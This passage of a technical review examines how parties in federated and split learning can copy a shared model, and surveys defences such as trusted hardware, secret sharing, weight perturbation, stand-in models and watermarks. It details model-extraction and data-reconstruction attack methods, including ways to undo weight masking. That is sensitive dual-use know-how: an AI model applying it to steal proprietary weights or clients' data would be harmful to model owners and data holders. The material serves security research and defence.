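The simplest way to protect the model is to keep more layers on the server, but this exposes the clients' data. The first layers of an image network preserve much of the original picture, so a server that receives their outputs can train another network to reconstruct the images. Each additional layer on the client usually discards more detail.

In the 2023 experiments, moving one layer from the clients to the server, which raised the server's share from four layers to five, roughly halved the error in the reconstructed images, from 0.0217 to 0.0114, and so revealed the private data more clearly. A split that protects the model by revealing patients' scans would defeat a hospital's purpose in using federated learning.

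Li and colleagues turn this into a rule that clients should hold the fewest layers that keep the reconstruction error above 0.025. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, they chose six client layers and left five on the server, the same split at which Train reached 90.8%. The threshold is also less firm than it looks, because the 2023 paper reported an error of only 0.0114 at that split.

The 2023 paper proposes L1 regularisation as a defence. This adds a training penalty proportional to the size of the client layers' weights, which limits how much useful information those layers can hold. The table shows the effect when the server holds five layers and the attacker uses Train with 1,000 images.

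| Strength of penalty | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 90.2% | 0.0114 |
| 0.00005 | 90.4% | 87.5% | 0.0270 |
| 0.0001 | 88.4% | 82.2% | 0.0239 |
| 0.0002 | 85.0% | 76.5% | 0.0145 |

The weakest penalty seems worthwhile for the clients, since it more than doubled the reconstruction error while lowering accuracy by only 1.3 points. It did little to protect the model, because the copy stayed within three points of the victim. The strongest penalty lowered the victim's accuracy by almost 7 points, and the copy was still far better than anything the attacker could have trained alone.

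Li and colleagues propose withholding gradients instead. Their attacker's loss is usually lower than an honest client's, so the server returns gradients only to clients whose loss is above a threshold based on the average. When the attacker had no training data, this cut EMGAN's accuracy by 43 points, to 38%. With a little training data, the attack still reached 75%. The defence fails when honest clients also have little data, as phones often do, because their losses then look like the attacker's. It would not stop the Train attack at all.

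A more promising approach is to make the data harder to reconstruct from the client layers, so that fewer of them are enough to protect it. The server can then keep more layers, and Li and colleagues found that EMGAN did much worse when the server kept more. However, the existing methods require the model's owner to have similar data for preliminary training, which a company coordinating several hospitals may lack.

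### When the server copies the clients' layers

The server's operator may also want the clients' part of the model, to make predictions without the clients or to keep all the revenue. In some systems the operator already has it. The server in the 2023 experiments averages the client layers itself, and a company that runs both of SplitFed's servers also has the client layers in practice if they are not encrypted. The operator would need to copy the layers only where clients keep them from the main server, as in the original form of split learning, in which clients take turns training and can pass their layers directly to each other.

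*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) assumes a server that follows the protocol and knows the design of the client's layers, but has no data of its own. The server starts with random weights for those layers and a guessed input. It adjusts first the input and then the weights to bring the resulting output closer to what the client sent, and repeats the two steps until the outputs match. The client cannot detect this because the server does it privately.

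When the client held one layer, the copied layer and the server's real layers together classified 97.45% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98% for the original model. On CIFAR-10, they classified 58.03% correctly, compared with 71% for the original. The attack weakened as the client held more layers, because many more combinations of weights and inputs could have produced the same output. With six client layers, the copy's accuracy was 63.3% on digits and 18.54% on CIFAR-10.

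*PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) avoids that search. The server needs a small set of labelled examples, but it does not need to know the design of the client's layers or use their outputs. It builds a substitute client and trains it through the server's real layers, which are learning from the real client's data at the same time. This is in effect the Train attack carried out by the server. The table compares the result with a model that the server trained alone on the same examples. In these tests, the client held two of the layers or blocks into which the researchers divided each network.

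| Task | Server's examples | Server alone | Substitute client with the server's layers | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 63.4% | 96.9% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 74.2% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 2,000 | 13.6% | 73.5% | about 80% |

The gain on Tiny ImageNet is 60 points, which is strong evidence that the server's layers contain much of what the model learned from the clients' data. In another test on CIFAR-10, the server had no pictures of deer. A model the server trained on its own never recognised a deer, but the attack's copy identified 70.2% of the deer pictures, compared with 95.2% for the original model.

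Gao and Zhang also report far better results than UnSplit's, but the comparison is weak because the attacks targeted different models, which on CIFAR-10 scored 71% for UnSplit and 93.2% for Gao and Zhang. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) criticises both attacks for assuming too much, because UnSplit needs the client's design and PCAT depends on having some of the private data. The second objection is only partly fair, since Gao and Zhang also tested PCAT with examples from outside the client's training set. It did less well as the server's examples became less like the client's.

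Defences designed for private data did little to stop either attack. One defence penalises the client's layers for producing outputs that correlate with the inputs. When a strong version was used against UnSplit on handwritten digits, the original model had an accuracy of 96.34% and the copy 96.35%. Gao and Zhang tested a similar method on CIFAR-10. At its strongest, it lowered the original's accuracy from 93.2% to 62.6%, and the copy was only 7.5 points behind. Differential privacy also made the original less accurate, and the copy stayed close to it.

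### When a party leaves a vertical federation

In vertical federated learning, one "active" party usually has the outcomes to predict, such as which borrowers repaid their loans. The "passive" parties hold only other features of the same people. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that the parties must keep cooperating after training, because each holds only part of the model. A party that could replace the others' parts would no longer have to share the profits.

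Yu and colleagues treat one common form of vertical learning, in which the active party trains the final layers, as split learning on data divided by column. UnSplit and PCAT should therefore work against it in principle, but PCAT's server needs examples of the same kind as the client's inputs. A bank that joined a federation to benefit from a retailer's purchase records probably has few such records of its own.

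A passive party has an easier task because it already has its data and its part of the model. In *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2023) tested what a passive party can do after it leaves. They split each CIFAR-10 image in half between two parties and gave the labels only to the active party. Together the parties reached 74.53% accuracy.

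The departing party kept its layers and trained a new classifier on top of them with 400 labelled examples. Using only the party's half of each image, the classifier reached 58.02%. A new model trained on all the labels reached 59.73%, so keeping the old layers removed the need for nearly all the labelling. Labels may be the active party's most expensive contribution, particularly if doctors had to provide them. Sun and colleagues do not report how well a new model performs with only 400 labels, so the exact saving is unclear.

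The other party's departure also harms the active party. The remaining model's accuracy fell to 51.24%, below the 62.84% that the active party could have reached by training alone, because the model had come to depend on the other party's outputs. Sun and colleagues reduced this dependence by randomly ignoring those outputs during training. This lowered joint accuracy by less than 1.5 points and let the active party do almost as well after the departure as if it had trained alone.

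DIMIP, a defence against copying, trains the passive party's layers so that their outputs reveal as little as possible about the labels. The active party trains a separate predictor to guess each label from those outputs alone, then sends back gradients that make the guesses worse while keeping the joint predictions accurate.

A party's outputs can help a prediction without revealing anything about the answer by themselves. Suppose each of two parties holds one bit, and the label is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, neither bit alone reveals anything about the label, but together they determine it. DIMIP pushes the passive party's outputs towards being useful only in combination, as these bits are.

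On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the accuracy of the departing party's new classifier to 10%, the same as random guessing, and lowered the joint model's accuracy by less than 2 points. Older defences that added noise to the gradients or removed parts of them lowered the joint model's accuracy by more than 12 points for the same protection. The new classifier stayed at random guessing even when the departing party had all the training labels, although a party with all the labels could discard its old layers and train a new model to about 60% accuracy.

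This is the best result for any defence of a divided model, with a large effect and only a small loss of accuracy. But the tests covered two parties and artificially divided photographs. In a real federation, a retailer's records may predict loan repayment quite well on their own, and hiding that information from the retailer's layers could reduce the bank's accuracy much more.

### Split language models

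Recent work on splitting language models has focused on attacks that recover the clients' text. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes a server that knows the client's layers and searches for text that would produce the outputs it received. In *FedSEA-LLaMA* (2025), the server trains an attack model on private text from a dishonest client, then uses that model to reconstruct what other clients sent. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes data reconstruction attacks. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a client can copy the server's part of a language model.

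The image results suggest that this would be difficult, because the server normally keeps most of a large model. But the attackers in those experiments had to train the missing layers from random weights, while a client fine-tuning a public language model could start from the public weights. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) splits GPT-2, a small public model with twelve layers, after the third or sixth layer. One version of its attacker has the client's layers from the public release. A dishonest client could likewise download the public version of the server's layers, and would lack only the changes made by fine-tuning. Some systems also give clients a compressed version of the server's layers.

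Such a client would not need to pay for labels either. A language model learns by predicting the next word or word fragment, so the client's own text supplies the correct answers. The client could join its fine-tuned layers to the public versions of the server's layers and train the whole model on that text. An experimenter would measure what the federation had added by comparing this copy with the same public model fine-tuned only on that client's text.

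## Tests of defences that hide the weights from clients

Federated learning methods described as providing "model privacy" often hide the model from the server but let every client read it. That suits hospitals or banks that jointly own a model and hire a company to run the server, but it does not help a company that owns the model and worries that its clients will copy it.

### Keys that the clients share

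*EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) extends secure aggregation so that the server cannot read the average it calculates. In the two-hospital example, the masked contributions were 3.55 from A and −3.05 from B. Each hospital now also adds a private random number, 1.20 for A and 0.70 for B. A sends 4.75 and B sends −2.35, which the server adds to get 2.40. The hospitals then exchange their private numbers in messages that the server forwards but cannot decrypt. They subtract the sum of those numbers, 1.90, from 2.40 to get the true average, 0.50.

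Liao and colleagues prove that this keeps the model secret from the server as long as no client helps it. However, each client holds the keys to the others' messages. A single client could give the server those keys or send it the model.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In *Federated Learning*, Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025) used it to hide the model from the server and gave every client the same decryption key. To reduce computation on small devices, each client encrypts its update with a fast conventional cipher, and the server converts the encrypted update into homomorphic form. With twelve clients, a digit classifier reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 99.0% without encryption. Each client uploaded over 2,000 times less data than with homomorphic encryption alone.

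The conversion took the server 1,451 seconds per client per round for a network of about 8,000 parameters. Because this time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the digit network from the 2016 experiments, with 1,663,370 weights, would take about three and a half days per client per round on the same machine. The conversion does not protect the model from the clients, because they decrypt it every round to train it.

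Other papers aim to protect the finished model but say less about the versions that clients receive during training. *Key-Embedded Privacy for Decentralized AI in Biomedical Omics* (2026) credits its method with protecting the final model's intellectual property, but the server sends the current global parameters to the selected clients in every round. If those parameters work without a further key, a client selected near the end of training could keep an almost finished model. The clients that receive the model may be untrusted, and *FuSeFL* (2025) calls the model's privacy an "often underappreciated" concern.

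The table shows which parties each kind of method excludes.

| Method | Server | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Reads the global model | Read the global model |
| Encryption with a key that the clients share | Excluded | Read the global model |
| Trusted hardware at the clients | Reads the global model, unless it also runs in trusted hardware | Excluded |
| Encryption with a key that only the server holds | Reads the global model | Excluded |
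| Secret sharing of the layers in training | Reads the global model | Excluded from those layers, but read the others |
| Altered weights | Reads the global model | Read an altered version |
| Stand-in model | Reads the global model | Read the stand-in |

### Locked virtual machines at the client

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that the computer's operator is not meant to be able to read. NVIDIA FLARE, the toolkit Ahamed and colleagues used for their federated models, can use a TEE to hide a model from the clients that train it. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* describes a version for computers on the clients' premises. The model and the training code run in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The client provides the hardware and the data but cannot log in.

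The virtual machine's disk is encrypted too, and the client must not get the key. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* explains how the machine obtains it:

1. The project's administrator builds a disk image containing the training software and encrypts it. A separate "trustee" service stores the key, together with the measurement that an unaltered machine should produce.
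2. The client copies the image to its own computer, attaches its training data and starts the virtual machine.
3. The processor calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the firmware, the core of the operating system, its start-up settings and a small program called InitApp.
4. InitApp sends the trustee this measurement, which the hardware has signed. If it matches the stored value, the trustee releases the key and the machine unlocks its disk.
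5. The machine runs a further check, called attestation, on both the processor and the graphics card. Training starts only if both pass.
6. During training, the client's machine and the server check each other periodically.

If the client changes one line of InitApp, the hash changes and the disk stays locked. For this to work, the builder has to turn on an option that includes the operating system's core and InitApp in the measurement. By default, the AMD processors in this design measure only the firmware, so a client could replace the other two unnoticed.

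The design also blocks the usual ways of getting data off the machine. It disables remote login and the console, blocks every network port that training does not need, and runs only code that the project has reviewed in advance. Only the project's administrator can download the global model. This suits a company that pays hospitals to help train its model, but hospitals that joined to receive the model would have to negotiate a different arrangement.

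Training should be as accurate as usual, because the calculations are the same. NVIDIA gives no figures for how much the protection slows it down. Each client needs a recent AMD server processor and an NVIDIA H100 or Blackwell graphics card, which many hospitals do not have. The feature is still a technical preview, and users must ask NVIDIA for the scripts that build the virtual machine. A second version runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and mainly protects the server. It is meant for participants willing to share their training code and model designs, so it offers less to an owner who distrusts the clients.

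NVIDIA lists four remaining risks:

- An attacker who changes the software before the machine starts could add code that copies the keys or the model.
- A bug or backdoor in the training software could leak the model from inside the protected area.
- The client might be able to read copies of the model that the software saves to the host computer's disk.
- Timing, power consumption and other side channels might reveal information about the calculation.

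The design also assumes that the person who builds the disk image is honest, that the computer used to build it is secure, and that the trustee service protects its keys. The client can read the application's log and edit a folder of local settings, so the reviewers have to make sure that neither can be used to extract weights.

Physical access is a greater problem in federated learning than in a cloud data centre, because the party with a reason to copy the model owns the computer. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device attached to the memory to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD server processors. A hospital is unlikely to try this, but a well-funded competitor might.

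Two earlier academic systems applied the same idea to other hardware. SecFL (2021) ran the training in Intel's protected enclaves. GradSec (2022) placed only selected layers in the protected area of ARM chips, the kind found in phones, because that area is small. GradSec was designed mainly to protect training data, and a client could still read the layers outside the protected area. Avent and colleagues warned in 2019 that phones might lack a suitable protected area, or have one too weak for training. Trusted hardware is therefore more practical for a few institutions than for millions of phones.

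### Training on weights that the client cannot read

Avent and colleagues also described a purely mathematical alternative, in which the server encrypts the global model homomorphically with a key that only it holds. The client uses its own data to compute an encrypted update and sends that back. For example, a client that receives an encrypted weight w can compute an encrypted 3w − 2 without learning w.

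The server could decrypt one client's update before averaging it with the others, which would expose that client's data. The encrypted calculations are also very slow, and even the best systems of the time needed a great deal of computing for one round of training on a deep network.

Secret sharing replaces the encryption with random numbers. It splits every value into two shares that add up to the value, and gives one share to the server and the other to the client. Adding shared values is easy, because each party adds its own shares. Multiplication requires some random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose the weight is 5 and the client's input is 3:

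| | Server's share | Client's share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 12 | −7 | 5 |
| Input x | −4 | 7 | 3 |
| Random number a | 9 | −7 | 2 |
| Random number b | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Product ab | 10 | −2 | 8 |

The parties work out w − a = 3 and x − b = −1 together and reveal both results to each other. This is safe because neither party knows a or b. The product they want is

wx = (w − a)(x − b) + a(x − b) + (w − a)b + ab

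The server uses its shares to calculate 9 × (−1) + 3 × 1 + 10 = 4. The client does the same with its own shares and adds the first term, −3, to get −3 + 7 + 9 − 2 = 11. The results add up to 15, the correct product, without the client learning the weight or the server learning the input.

You, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *PriFFT*, used this approach to fine-tune language models. Functions other than addition and multiplication need approximations. For the exponential function, the parties calculate

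e^x ≈ (1 + x / 2^m)^(2^m)

by squaring a number m times. With x = 1, three squarings give 2.566 and eight give 2.713, compared with the true value of 2.718. Each squaring requires another exchange of messages, so accuracy costs time.

The experiments covered nine models with up to 355 million parameters. On three language tasks, the more precise version of the method lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.5 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A faster version, which rounds some results less precisely, lowered it by 1.4 to 3.6 points.

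Communication is the larger drawback. With the more precise version, one batch of 64 examples required 365 MB of traffic for BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters. A client with 10,000 examples would exchange about 57 GB in a single pass through its data, or about 9 GB with the faster version. A batch took 3.0 seconds with the precise version and 1.2 seconds with the faster one on a fast local network with a delay of 0.21 milliseconds. The method would be much slower over the internet, where each exchange takes longer.

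The method also hides less of the model than its stated aim of protecting the parameters suggests. You and colleagues split only the layers that change during fine-tuning, which in these tests were the last few. The client can read the rest of the model, called the backbone, as an ordinary file. This was harmless in the experiments because the backbones were already public, but a company using the method with a proprietary language model would give clients most of that model.

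A client that can read the backbone can train new final layers on its own data, much as the attacker in the split-learning experiments did. But the backbone stays frozen here, so it contains nothing learned from the other clients. Secret sharing therefore protects what the federation adds to the model if the parties follow the protocol, as the security proofs assume.

### Altered weights

A much more efficient approach is for the server to alter the weights before sending them to clients, in a way it can later undo. In *An Accuracy-Lossless Perturbation Method for Defending Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), the server adds random noise to the model and later removes the effect of the noise from the combined gradients. But the server could also recover each client's true gradients, which may reveal that client's data. Yang, Peng and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Efficiently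 Achieving Secure Model Training and Secure Aggregation to Ensure Bidirectional Privacy-Preservation* by having clients add their own noise, most of which cancels when the server combines their gradients.

Take a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The hidden weight is 2 and the output weight is 3, so an input of 1 gives a hidden value of 2 and an output of 6. The server alters the weights in two steps:

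- It multiplies the hidden weight by 5 and divides the output weight by 5, which makes them 10 and 0.6. The output is still 6.
- It adds 0.4 to the output weight, which becomes 1.0. The output is now 10.

The client trains this altered network and returns its gradients with two correction terms. The server knows the numbers 5 and 0.4, so it can calculate the gradients for the true network. It chooses new random numbers for each round.

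With five clients and CIFAR-10, this adds less than a second to each pass through the data, which took 2.19 seconds, compared with 1.37 for ordinary FedAvg. PILE, an earlier method that combines altered weights with homomorphic encryption, took about an hour. The new method's model reached 83.15% accuracy, against 84.60% for FedAvg. On a breast cancer task with five clients, the new method took about twice as long as FedAvg and lost half a point of accuracy. Yang and colleagues note that two other encrypted methods hide only the finished model, because the server sends out readable weights in all the earlier rounds.

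### What a zero chance of recovery means

Yang and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that the "possibility that clients obtain true global model" is zero. They argue that infinitely many combinations of true weights and random numbers could have produced the altered weights that a client sees. The client cannot tell which combination is real, and the chance of picking one exact point from a continuous range is zero.

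The theorem shows only that a client cannot recover the exact weights, and the same argument would apply to noise that hides almost nothing. If a weight is 0.437 and the server adds a random number between −0.001 and 0.001, the client's chance of naming the exact weight is still zero, but it knows the weight to within a thousandth. A copier does not need the exact weights, because a copy with errors that small would usually work as well as the original.

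A copier cares whether the altered network reveals the true network's answers. Multiplying and dividing by 5 changed the weights but left the output at 6, so it did not hide the answer. Only the added 0.4 changed the output.

A further theorem in the paper's appendix shows how little that addition hides. For the networks it covers, the altered output ŷ and the true output y satisfy

ŷ = y + αr

where α is the sum of the values that enter the last layer and r is a list of secret numbers, one for each output. In the example, α is 10 and r is 0.4, so the altered output is 6 + 10 × 0.4 = 10. The client runs the altered network on its own computer and can see both ŷ and α. Only r is missing. For a classifier with ten classes, r contains ten numbers, however many weights the network has.

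A client with labelled records has a good chance of estimating those ten numbers. It knows the correct answers for its records, and a well-trained model's true outputs should be close to them. Each record thus provides evidence about r, and combining more records should improve the estimate. The paper's summary theorem does not rule this out, because it guarantees only that clients learn nothing about the model "except for the information deriving from" their own data, which every client in a federation has.

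Yang and colleagues tested whether a client could use the altered model to find out which records were in the training data. The attack succeeded 50.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing, compared with 72.0% under FedAvg. That is a good result against an attacker who takes the altered outputs at face value. But Yang and colleagues did not test a client that tries to remove the noise. As with noisy predictions, the defence also needs testing against an attacker who knows how it works.

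### Stand-ins for a language model

The owner of a large language model can also keep the full model and send clients a weaker substitute. In offsite-tuning, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2023, a client receives a few of the model's original layers, called the adapter, and a compressed imitation of the layers in between, called the emulator. The client trains the adapter on its own data while the emulator stays fixed. The owner then puts the trained adapter back into the full model. FedOT and FedBiOT extend this to several clients, and ScaleOT uses reinforcement learning to decide how to compress the model.

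In any such method, the stand-in must resemble the full model closely enough for the training to carry over, but a client can keep the stand-in. Suppose the owner's full model scores 80% on a task after this training, the stand-in scores 74% by itself, and a public model that the client tunes alone scores 70%. A client that keeps the stand-in has a model that scores 4 points higher than the one it could have tuned alone and 6 points lower than the owner's. A better stand-in would probably improve the owner's model, but it would also give the client a better model to keep.

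In *FedProxy*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that offsite-tuning and its federated versions consistently performed worse than fine-tuning the full model centrally on all clients' pooled data. They attribute this to the small number of layers that clients can train. Their own method, which gives clients a complete smaller model to train, performed almost as well as central fine-tuning.

To make the smaller model, the server removes whole blocks of layers from the large one. It scores each block by how much the block changes the data passing through it:

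score = 1 − average cosine similarity between the block's input and output

A block's score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its input and its output. The similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A block that turns (3, 4) into (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 and a score of 0.04, while one that turns (3, 4) into (5, 0) has a similarity of 15/25 = 0.60 and a score of 0.40. The server sends the blocks with the highest scores to the clients. After training, it copies these blocks back into their original positions in the large model.

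This makes the transfer simple, but it gives clients much of what the owner wants to protect. The clients hold exact copies of blocks from the finished model, including everything those blocks learned from other clients. These are the blocks that scored as most important, and the owner withholds only the least important ones. Fan and colleagues tested models compressed by 30% and 50%, so the clients had roughly half of the large model or more.

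Fan and colleagues say the smaller model retains strong general abilities in reasoning and following instructions, which makes it a good starting point for training but also worth keeping. The large models in the experiments were LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, which anyone can download, so nothing was at risk. The owner of a proprietary model would need to compare the smaller model after training with the best public model of the same size.

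*Enhancing Model Privacy in Federated Learning with Random Masking and Quantization* (2025) proposes a different kind of stand-in, in which the server hides a random part of the model and stores the other weights with less precision, so that a client cannot recover their exact values. Lower precision alone gives little protection. A weight of 0.437 might only change to 0.44, and companies often round weights this way to make their own models cheaper to run. Hiding part of the model protects it more, but if the server hides a different part in each round, a client that joins many rounds may be able to piece together most of the model.

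### Predictions from a hidden model

None of these four approaches stops anyone from copying the finished model through its predictions, because that kind of attack doesn't require access to the weights. An owner who sells predictions still needs the query limits and monitoring described earlier.

Hiding the weights can also make those measures harder to apply. If the finished model runs in a locked virtual machine at a hospital, the hospital can query it without going through the owner's servers, so the owner has to build any limit into the virtual machine.

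A client may also be able to combine what it kept from training with answers it buys later. If it saved the altered weights from the last round and the service returns exact scores, it could closely approximate the secret list r by comparing one of those scores with the altered network's output for the same input. A client that kept a stand-in for a language model could train it further on the full model's answers, and would probably need fewer answers than an attacker starting from scratch.

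## Tests of marks that identify a copied model

A watermark can help an owner who cannot prevent copying to recognise a copy of the model. A client fingerprint, which differs for each client's copy, can help a federation identify which client leaked it.

### Marks in the weights and marks in the answers

*When Federated Learning meets Watermarking* (Lansari, Bellafqira and colleagues, 2023) divides watermarks by the access an owner needs to check them. A white-box mark is a pattern inside the model, usually a string of bits in its weights, so the owner must be able to inspect the suspect model. A black-box mark is a set of unusual answers to secret inputs called triggers, so the owner can check it through a prediction API.

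To write one bit of a mark into three weights, the owner chooses a secret key, such as (1, 2, −1), multiplies each weight by the matching number in the key, and adds the results. A negative total stands for 0 and a positive one for 1. Weights of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5 give 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.6, which stands for 0. If the owner wants a 1, they add a penalty during training that pushes the total above zero. The weights might then become 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4, which give 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4. A longer mark needs one key per bit.

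For a black-box mark, the owner might train an animal classifier to label images of random noise marked with a red cross as "frog". An unrelated model is unlikely to give that answer. The owner normally mixes these trigger images with ordinary training data so that the model learns them without losing accuracy on its real task.

### What federated training does to a mark

Clients retrain the model in every round, which can erase a mark. Tekgul and colleagues trained models on 100 triggers, which are inputs paired with chosen labels, before federated training started. By the end, the models gave the chosen labels for only about 27% of the triggers on handwritten digits and 15% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. Marking only the finished model does not work, because a client can keep the unmarked version from the round before. The server therefore has to renew the mark every round,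 even though it has no training data to mix with the triggers.

WAFFLE, their solution, works as follows:

1. The server generates 100 noise images and adds one of ten patterns to each. Each pattern has its own label.
2. It trains the initial model on these triggers until the model gets them all right.
3. After averaging the clients' weights in each round, it retrains the global model briefly on the triggers alone.
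4. It sends the marked model to the next group of clients.

With 100 clients, the final models got about 99% of the triggers right. WAFFLE lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.7 points and added about 3% to the computation.

But retraining on noise alone can sharply reduce the accuracy of other networks. In *FedTracker*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022) applied WAFFLE to networks with batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using the average and spread of the data. Noise images have a very different average and spread from photographs. One network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 86% to about 30%, and another's fell from about 89% to 24%.

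FedTracker freezes the normalisation layers while the model learns the triggers. It also uses past changes to the global model to estimate which direction improves the real task. Suppose that direction is (1, 2) and learning the triggers requires a change of (1, −1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding gives 1 − 2 = −1, and a negative result means that the change works against the task. The server instead uses the nearest change that does not, (1.2, −0.6), which gives zero. The marked models were within one point of unmarked models in accuracy and got between 81% and 99.9% of the triggers right.

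### When every client adds a mark

Joint owners may each want their own proof of ownership. In FedIPR, which Li, Fan and colleagues published in 2022, each client adds its own mark during local training, and the server averages the uploaded weights. But if client A's mark requires a particular weight to be positive and client B's requires the same weight to be negative, A might upload 0.3 and B −0.3. The average is zero, which meets neither requirement.

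A model with enough weights can carry many marks at once. Shao and colleagues cite a proof from the FedIPR paper that suitable weights exist if the total number of bits does not exceed the number of weights used for marking. Twenty clients with 100 bits each would therefore need 2,000 weights to guarantee that all their marks fit. *FedSOV* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested FedIPR with 100 bits per client. As the number of clients grew, the share of bits read correctly fell towards 50%, the result expected from an unmarked model. *FedSOV* proposes a competing method, but its results are consistent with the limit on capacity.

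FedIPR cannot identify a leaker, because every client receives the same averaged model with the same marks.

### Matching a suspect to one of ten clients

Suppose a server gives each of ten clients a copy of a model with ten possible labels. Each copy has been trained to give chosen labels for its own set of ten triggers. A suspect model later appears for sale. It gives the chosen label for nine of client 7's triggers and for no more than two of any other client's.

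An unrelated model that answered at random would match each trigger with probability 0.1. Its chance of matching at least five of one client's ten triggers is

P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0016

with k running from 5 to 10 and C(10, k) counting the ways to choose k triggers from ten. The server checks ten sets, so the chance of at least one false match is about 1.6%. Requiring eight matches lowers it to about four in a million. For sets of 100 triggers, Tekgul and colleagues require 47 matches, which puts the chance of a false match below 2⁻⁶⁴. Even across ten clients, that is less than one in a quintillion (10¹⁸).

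This calculation assumes that the answers are independent. Noise images with the same pattern look alike, and an unrelated model might give them all the same label. WAFFLE's 100 triggers would then be equivalent to only ten independent ones, and the chance of at least 47 matches would rise to 0.16%. An owner can check for this by first trying the triggers on unrelated models.

Clients are harder to tell apart when all their copies come from the same global model. In *Who Leaked the Model?*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023) gave 100 clients different trigger patterns but had only ten labels to assign to the triggers. They traced fewer than 13% of the copies correctly. Of eight wrong matches they list, seven confused two clients whose triggers had the same label.

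### A distinct copy for each client

Yu and colleagues avoid this confusion with decodable unique watermarks, which give each client its own label outside the model's normal task:

1. The server takes about 500 images unrelated to the task and uses an existing encoder network to hide the client's key in each one.
2. It temporarily replaces the model's final layer with a secret decoder that has at least one output per client.
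3. It trains the other layers until the images produce the client's key, with a penalty for moving far from the global model.
4. It puts the original final layer back and sends the copy to the client.

Yu and colleagues marked each client's copy of the model and tested whether they could trace it after the client had trained it further. They traced every copy correctly with 40 clients on digits and with 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With 600 clients on digits, they still traced every copy, although the share of triggers that decoded correctly fell from 99% to 73%. The marks lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 2.3 percentage points, and marking took about one second per client.

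FedTracker writes a 128-bit fingerprint into the normalisation weights of each client's copy, in addition to the shared trigger mark. Counting the matching bits can leave several clients tied, so Shao and colleagues also measure how strongly each bit matches. In one test with 30 clients, counting bits traced only 23.3% of copies to the right client. The score that includes match strength traced every copy correctly in that test and in their others, which had up to 50 clients.

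Both methods need the suspected model's weights to trace a leak. Yu and colleagues say that theirs does not, but its check attaches the secret decoder to the model's inner layers, which an ordinary prediction API does not expose. For a suspected model behind an API, they suggest adding a shared trigger mark. That mark can show that the model came from the federation, but the owner still needs access to the model's internals to find out which client leaked it.

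### Tracing leaks when the server cannot read the model

A server can add fingerprints only if it can read the global model, which it can do under masked secure aggregation but not when encryption hides the average from it. In *FedCIP*, the clients add the marks instead and replace them after a set number of rounds. The server can use the mark in a leaked model to tell when the model was made, then check its records for the clients that took part at that time. If the same client leaks repeatedly, the server can look for a client that took part in every period from which a model leaked.

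The paper estimates that K × Cⁿ suspects remain after n leaks, where K is the number of clients and C is the share selected each time. With ten clients and half selected, this falls below one after four leaks (10 × 0.5⁴ = 0.625). The estimate is optimistic, because if the server chooses clients at random, there is about a 32% chance that at least one innocent client was also selected all four times.

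The method is of little use to a hospital consortium whose members all join every round, because every list is then the same. Even when only half of ten clients take part, a single leak of the finished model leaves five suspects.

### Marks that a server cannot claim

Clients who own a model jointly may also distrust the server, which could erase their marks or present the model as its own. *FLClear* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lets each client hide a recognisable picture, such as a logo, in the shared weights. The client builds a reversed version of the network with the same weights that turns a short list of numbers into an image. Training adjusts the weights so that the client's secret list produces its picture and most other lists do not. The client also keeps some normalisation statistics private, which makes the picture hard for anyone else to reproduce.

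The recovered pictures had a structural similarity to the originals above 0.9 (identical images score 1) on most data sets with 10 to 50 clients. When an attacker with full access to the global model added its own picture, the genuine pictures remained clearer than the attacker's.

A dishonest server could instead leave the weights unchanged and search for another list of numbers that produces a client's logo. Gu and colleagues report that all such forgeries failed when the images had to match with a similarity of at least 0.9. When the threshold was lowered to 0.5, 22% succeeded against the digits model in one configuration, though none did against the other three models. A strict threshold can also reject genuine marks, since compressing or pruning the clothing classifier reduced the similarity of some of its genuine pictures to about 0.8.

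### Marks in the clients' part of a split model

In split learning, the server may own a model but be unable to read its first layers, which the clients keep. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the server can mark those layers through the gradients it returns. The paper considers the U-shaped version, in which clients also keep the labels and the last layers.

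Suppose the client sends two outputs, 2 and 1, and the server's secret key is (1, −3). Weighted by the key, the outputs add up to 2 − 3 = −1, but the mark requires a positive total. The server therefore adds a small term to the gradient, which leads the client to raise the first output and lower the second. The server limits this term in proportion to the ordinary gradient to make it hard for the client to notice. In tests on two data sets and four network designs, Dai and colleagues could usually detect the mark with little loss of accuracy, and it withstood the removal attacks they tried.

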